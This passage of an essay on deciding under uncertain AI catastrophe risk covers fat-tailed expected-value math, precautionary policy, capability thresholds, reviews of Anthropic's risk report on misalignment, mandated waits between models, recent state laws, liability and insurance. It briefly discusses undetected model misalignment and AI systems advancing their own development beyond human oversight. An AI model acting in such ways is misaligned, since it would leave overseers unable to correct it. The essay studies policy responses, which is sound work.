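Suppose the chance that C falls below x is x^k, for x between 0 and 1. The lower k is, the fatter the tail of very bad outcomes. The average value of an extra unit is then

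∫ x^(−η) × k x^(k − 1) dx = k / (k − η) if k is above η,

and it is infinite otherwise. With η = 2, the average is 3 when k is 3 and 21 when k is 2.1. When k is 2 or less, people should give up almost everything they have today for slightly more security.

Weitzman's dismal theorem shows that limited data lead to the infinite case. People have to use a finite record to estimate how variable future growth is, and their remaining uncertainty makes the tail fat enough that the average is infinite for any η above zero. Weitzman took this as a warning that a cost-benefit analysis may depend mostly on its assumptions about the extremes, not as a reason for society to spend everything on the climate.

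William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result also requires the value of an extra unit of consumption to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as if it did, since they accept a small risk of death to drive to a restaurant. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck showed that the average is finite once this value has a ceiling, and that a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

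The replies make the average finite, but it still depends heavily on the assumed floor for consumption. If η is 2 and k is 1, the average is 199 when consumption can't fall below a hundredth of today's level, and 1,999 when it can fall to a thousandth. An analyst can't determine which floor to use from any climate record or AI benchmark.

In the worked case, the $10 trillion loss plays this role. If everyone alive died and each life were valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the loss would be $83,000 trillion. Delay would then be best at any probability above about 1 in 740,000. Nearly every published forecast of extinction from AI is higher than that, including those by sceptics. Someone who accepts this value for a life should therefore spend less time estimating p(doom) and more time working out whether a delay would reduce the risk.

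### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance "even if the risk is negligible". One reader objected that, because the risk is uncertain, it could also be high, so the policies should be helpful in that case too.

The worked case supports the reader's point. At p = 0, the trigger costs $0.5 billion and achieves nothing, so it fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Suppose monitoring also catches ordinary software faults worth $0.6 billion. The trigger then pays for itself even if there is no chance of a disaster, so it passes the test, and doing nothing is never the best option. But a policy that passes the test can still be much too weak. If the risk is 10 per cent, the government loses an expected $35 billion by choosing the trigger instead of delay.

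Narayanan and Kapoor advise judging each policy at the lowest plausible probability, while Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule uses the highest. Narayanan and Kapoor defend their choice by arguing that governments owe the public a justification for burdensome restrictions. They think this matters most when a restriction burdens some people more than others. For example, a ban on releasing models that anyone can download would hurt the people and companies that use them.

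This is a good argument about who should have to justify a restriction, but it leaves out the people who would die in a disaster. They haven't agreed to the risk, just as the people being restricted haven't agreed to the restriction. People can refuse a risk without proof of harm, as they would refuse to play Russian roulette without checking whether the gun is loaded. Taleb therefore puts the burden of proof on those who oppose the restriction, writing that people need "evidence of safety—not evidence of lack of safety".

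If every new product needed proof that it could never contribute to a catastrophe, nothing would reach the market. But some precautions would come too late if they all had to wait for proof of danger. It seems reasonable to require more justification for precautions that impose a greater burden, so a ten-year ban would need much more than inexpensive monitoring.

When statistics fail, Taleb also suggests changing the exposure by "clipping tails". Suppose a government spends $20 billion so that hospitals and payment systems can run without AI, and this limits the damage from any AI disaster to $1 trillion. This protection is worth buying if the risk of disaster is above about 0.2 per cent. It also helps during an ordinary power cut, so it nearly passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test as well. Such measures only work for disasters that leave something to protect.

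### Capability thresholds

AI companies have mostly avoided stating an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Their safety frameworks instead use capability thresholds, which specify the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards once a model has them. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that this is because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine whether a model meets a risk threshold, such as a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a given disaster. They consider risk thresholds the more principled standard, and recommend using them to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

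A capability threshold works like the trigger in the worked case. The developer runs tests now and takes expensive measures only if a warning sign appears. Robust decision making often produces adaptive plans of this kind. People don't have to agree on p as long as they can agree on whether the sign has appeared.

A warning threshold is of little use if evaluators can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

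Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two of them since the previous report, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons for an update, such as clarifying a badly worded threshold, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has clarified the threshold or weakened it for its own convenience.

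A threshold also needs to trigger a response when a model crosses it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei replied that the company needs the flexibility. That may be true when competitors keep going, but a threshold achieves nothing if the company can ignore it.

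Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would prefer caps on the computing power companies use for AI research. Lifland thinks that, given the state of the science of risk assessment, a government that blocks particular models cannot avoid contested judgements. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but someone would still have to choose the level of the cap, and a person who thought the risk was 0.01 per cent would set the cap much higher than a person who thought it was 20 per cent.

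### What "low" risk means

Anthropic's report does assess risk, but in words rather than percentages. It argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These judgements are steps in a chain like Carlsmith's.

Readers could turn those words into different numbers. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" as 1 per cent and "somewhat likely" as 75 per cent, while another takes them as 10 and 55 per cent. If every unmitigated case led to a catastrophe, the first reader's risk would be 0.25 per cent and the second reader's 4.5 per cent. In the worked case, that gap is enough to change the choice between the trigger and delay. Words avoid false precision, but here they also make it hard to tell whether the writer and the reader agree about what to do.

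The August report rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than alignment training or safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

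These two conclusions are compatible because they answer different questions. A company that wants to minimise expected loss acts on its best guess, so it can carry on. A regulator using Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule acts on the top of the range, the highest probability that no one can confidently rule out, so it would ask for more evidence first.

The review doesn't specify the top of the range, so nobody can properly apply Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to it. Its evidence was limited to Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact what Jurkovic and colleagues wrote, although it made no redactions. A verdict that depends on limited capabilities also goes out of date as models improve.

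### A fixed wait between models

Amodei's November essay proposes a rule that doesn't require estimating each model's risk. A company that finishes training a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The aim is to stop AI systems from advancing their own development faster than people can follow.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The article contrasts the 14 days with Amodei's own recommendation and mentions pressure from investors and competitors.

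A fixed wait resembles the choice that minimises regret. If the danger turns out to be tiny, the company has lost only a known number of days. If the danger turns out to be large, the regret is harder to limit, because a wait that is too short could leave nearly all of the risk in place.

Lifland has estimated what the measures would achieve, with wide uncertainty around each median.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
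|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. The length of a pause is evidently a poor guide to its effect.

Even with a good estimate of the delay, we don't know how much risk it removes, because two extra months help only if people use them to make the models safer. Some evidence suggests they would. The Straits Times reports Amodei as saying that the training delay let Anthropic move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. But nobody knows how much those repairs reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Without that figure, a government can't determine whether 14 days, 90 days or several years is the right length,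 and people rely on their view of p instead. Häggström and Lifland, who think the danger is great, want much more than 90 days.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't specify how probable such an incident must be. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, which capability thresholds they use and how they assess them. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

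New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Neither law is a decision rule, because neither tells a company which risks to accept. They resemble the early steps of robust decision making, in which people set out their plans and look for the conditions under which those plans fail. Their weakness is that a company can choose a lax threshold, publish it and comply. A $1 million fine is also only 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that New York's rules cover.

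Incident reports may be the most valuable part. Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count the harms of drugs. This work has barely begun for AI, but reports of small failures could eventually give forecasters a record to use in forecasting medium-sized ones.

Courts have a rule that is much closer to break-even analysis. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss:

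B < P × L.

Amodei wants to keep this kind of liability. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. But Hand's rule requires a value for P, and a jury would face the same disagreement about it as everyone else. In the worst disasters, the damage would also exceed what the company could pay. A company worth $1 trillion that caused the $10 trillion disaster in the worked case would lose only a tenth of the total, so its break-even probabilities would be ten times as high. It would have a financial reason to choose delay only if the risk exceeded about 11 per cent.

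### How insurers handle AI losses

Insurers need a numerical probability to set a premium. For a policy that pays out a fixed sum, they start with the probability of a claim multiplied by that sum, plus an allowance for expenses and for the capital needed to survive a bad year. The payout limit caps the insurer's loss on the policy, as Taleb recommends, but the customer or the public bears any loss above it.

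When the probability is uncertain, underwriters tend to price towards the top of their range of estimates. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) found that underwriters would charge more for a risk with ambiguous odds than for a comparable one with known odds. Pricing this way is close to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, and it can destroy the market. Suppose a policy pays $100 million, the insurer thinks the chance of a claim is between 0.1 and 2 per cent, and the customer thinks it is 0.5 per cent. At 2 per cent the premium is $2 million, but the customer puts the expected payout at $500,000 and will probably go without insurance.

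Shared causes are an even bigger problem. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 such customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a claim. If their AI systems fail independently, the insurer can expect about ten claims and almost never more than 20, which would cost $2 billion. If they all use the same model and any failure would affect all of them at once, there is a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 claims, which would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the insurer can cover only the independent failures at an ordinary price.

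Insurers have responded by covering some AI losses and excluding others. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised, and those failures are frequent enough to measure. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. An insurer that uses one is choosing based on the worst case. The exclusion protects the insurer from those losses but doesn't reduce the underlying danger.

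American insurers similarly began to exclude terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Under the current terms, the government pays 80 per cent of insured losses above each insurer's deductible, and the cover stops when total losses reach $100 billion in a year. Insurers can sell policies without knowing the chance of a huge attack because taxpayers bear most of that uncertainty. A similar scheme for AI would make cover easier to buy, but AI companies would have less reason to prevent the largest losses unless the government charged them for the protection. To set a fair charge, the government would need the probability that the insurers couldn't estimate.
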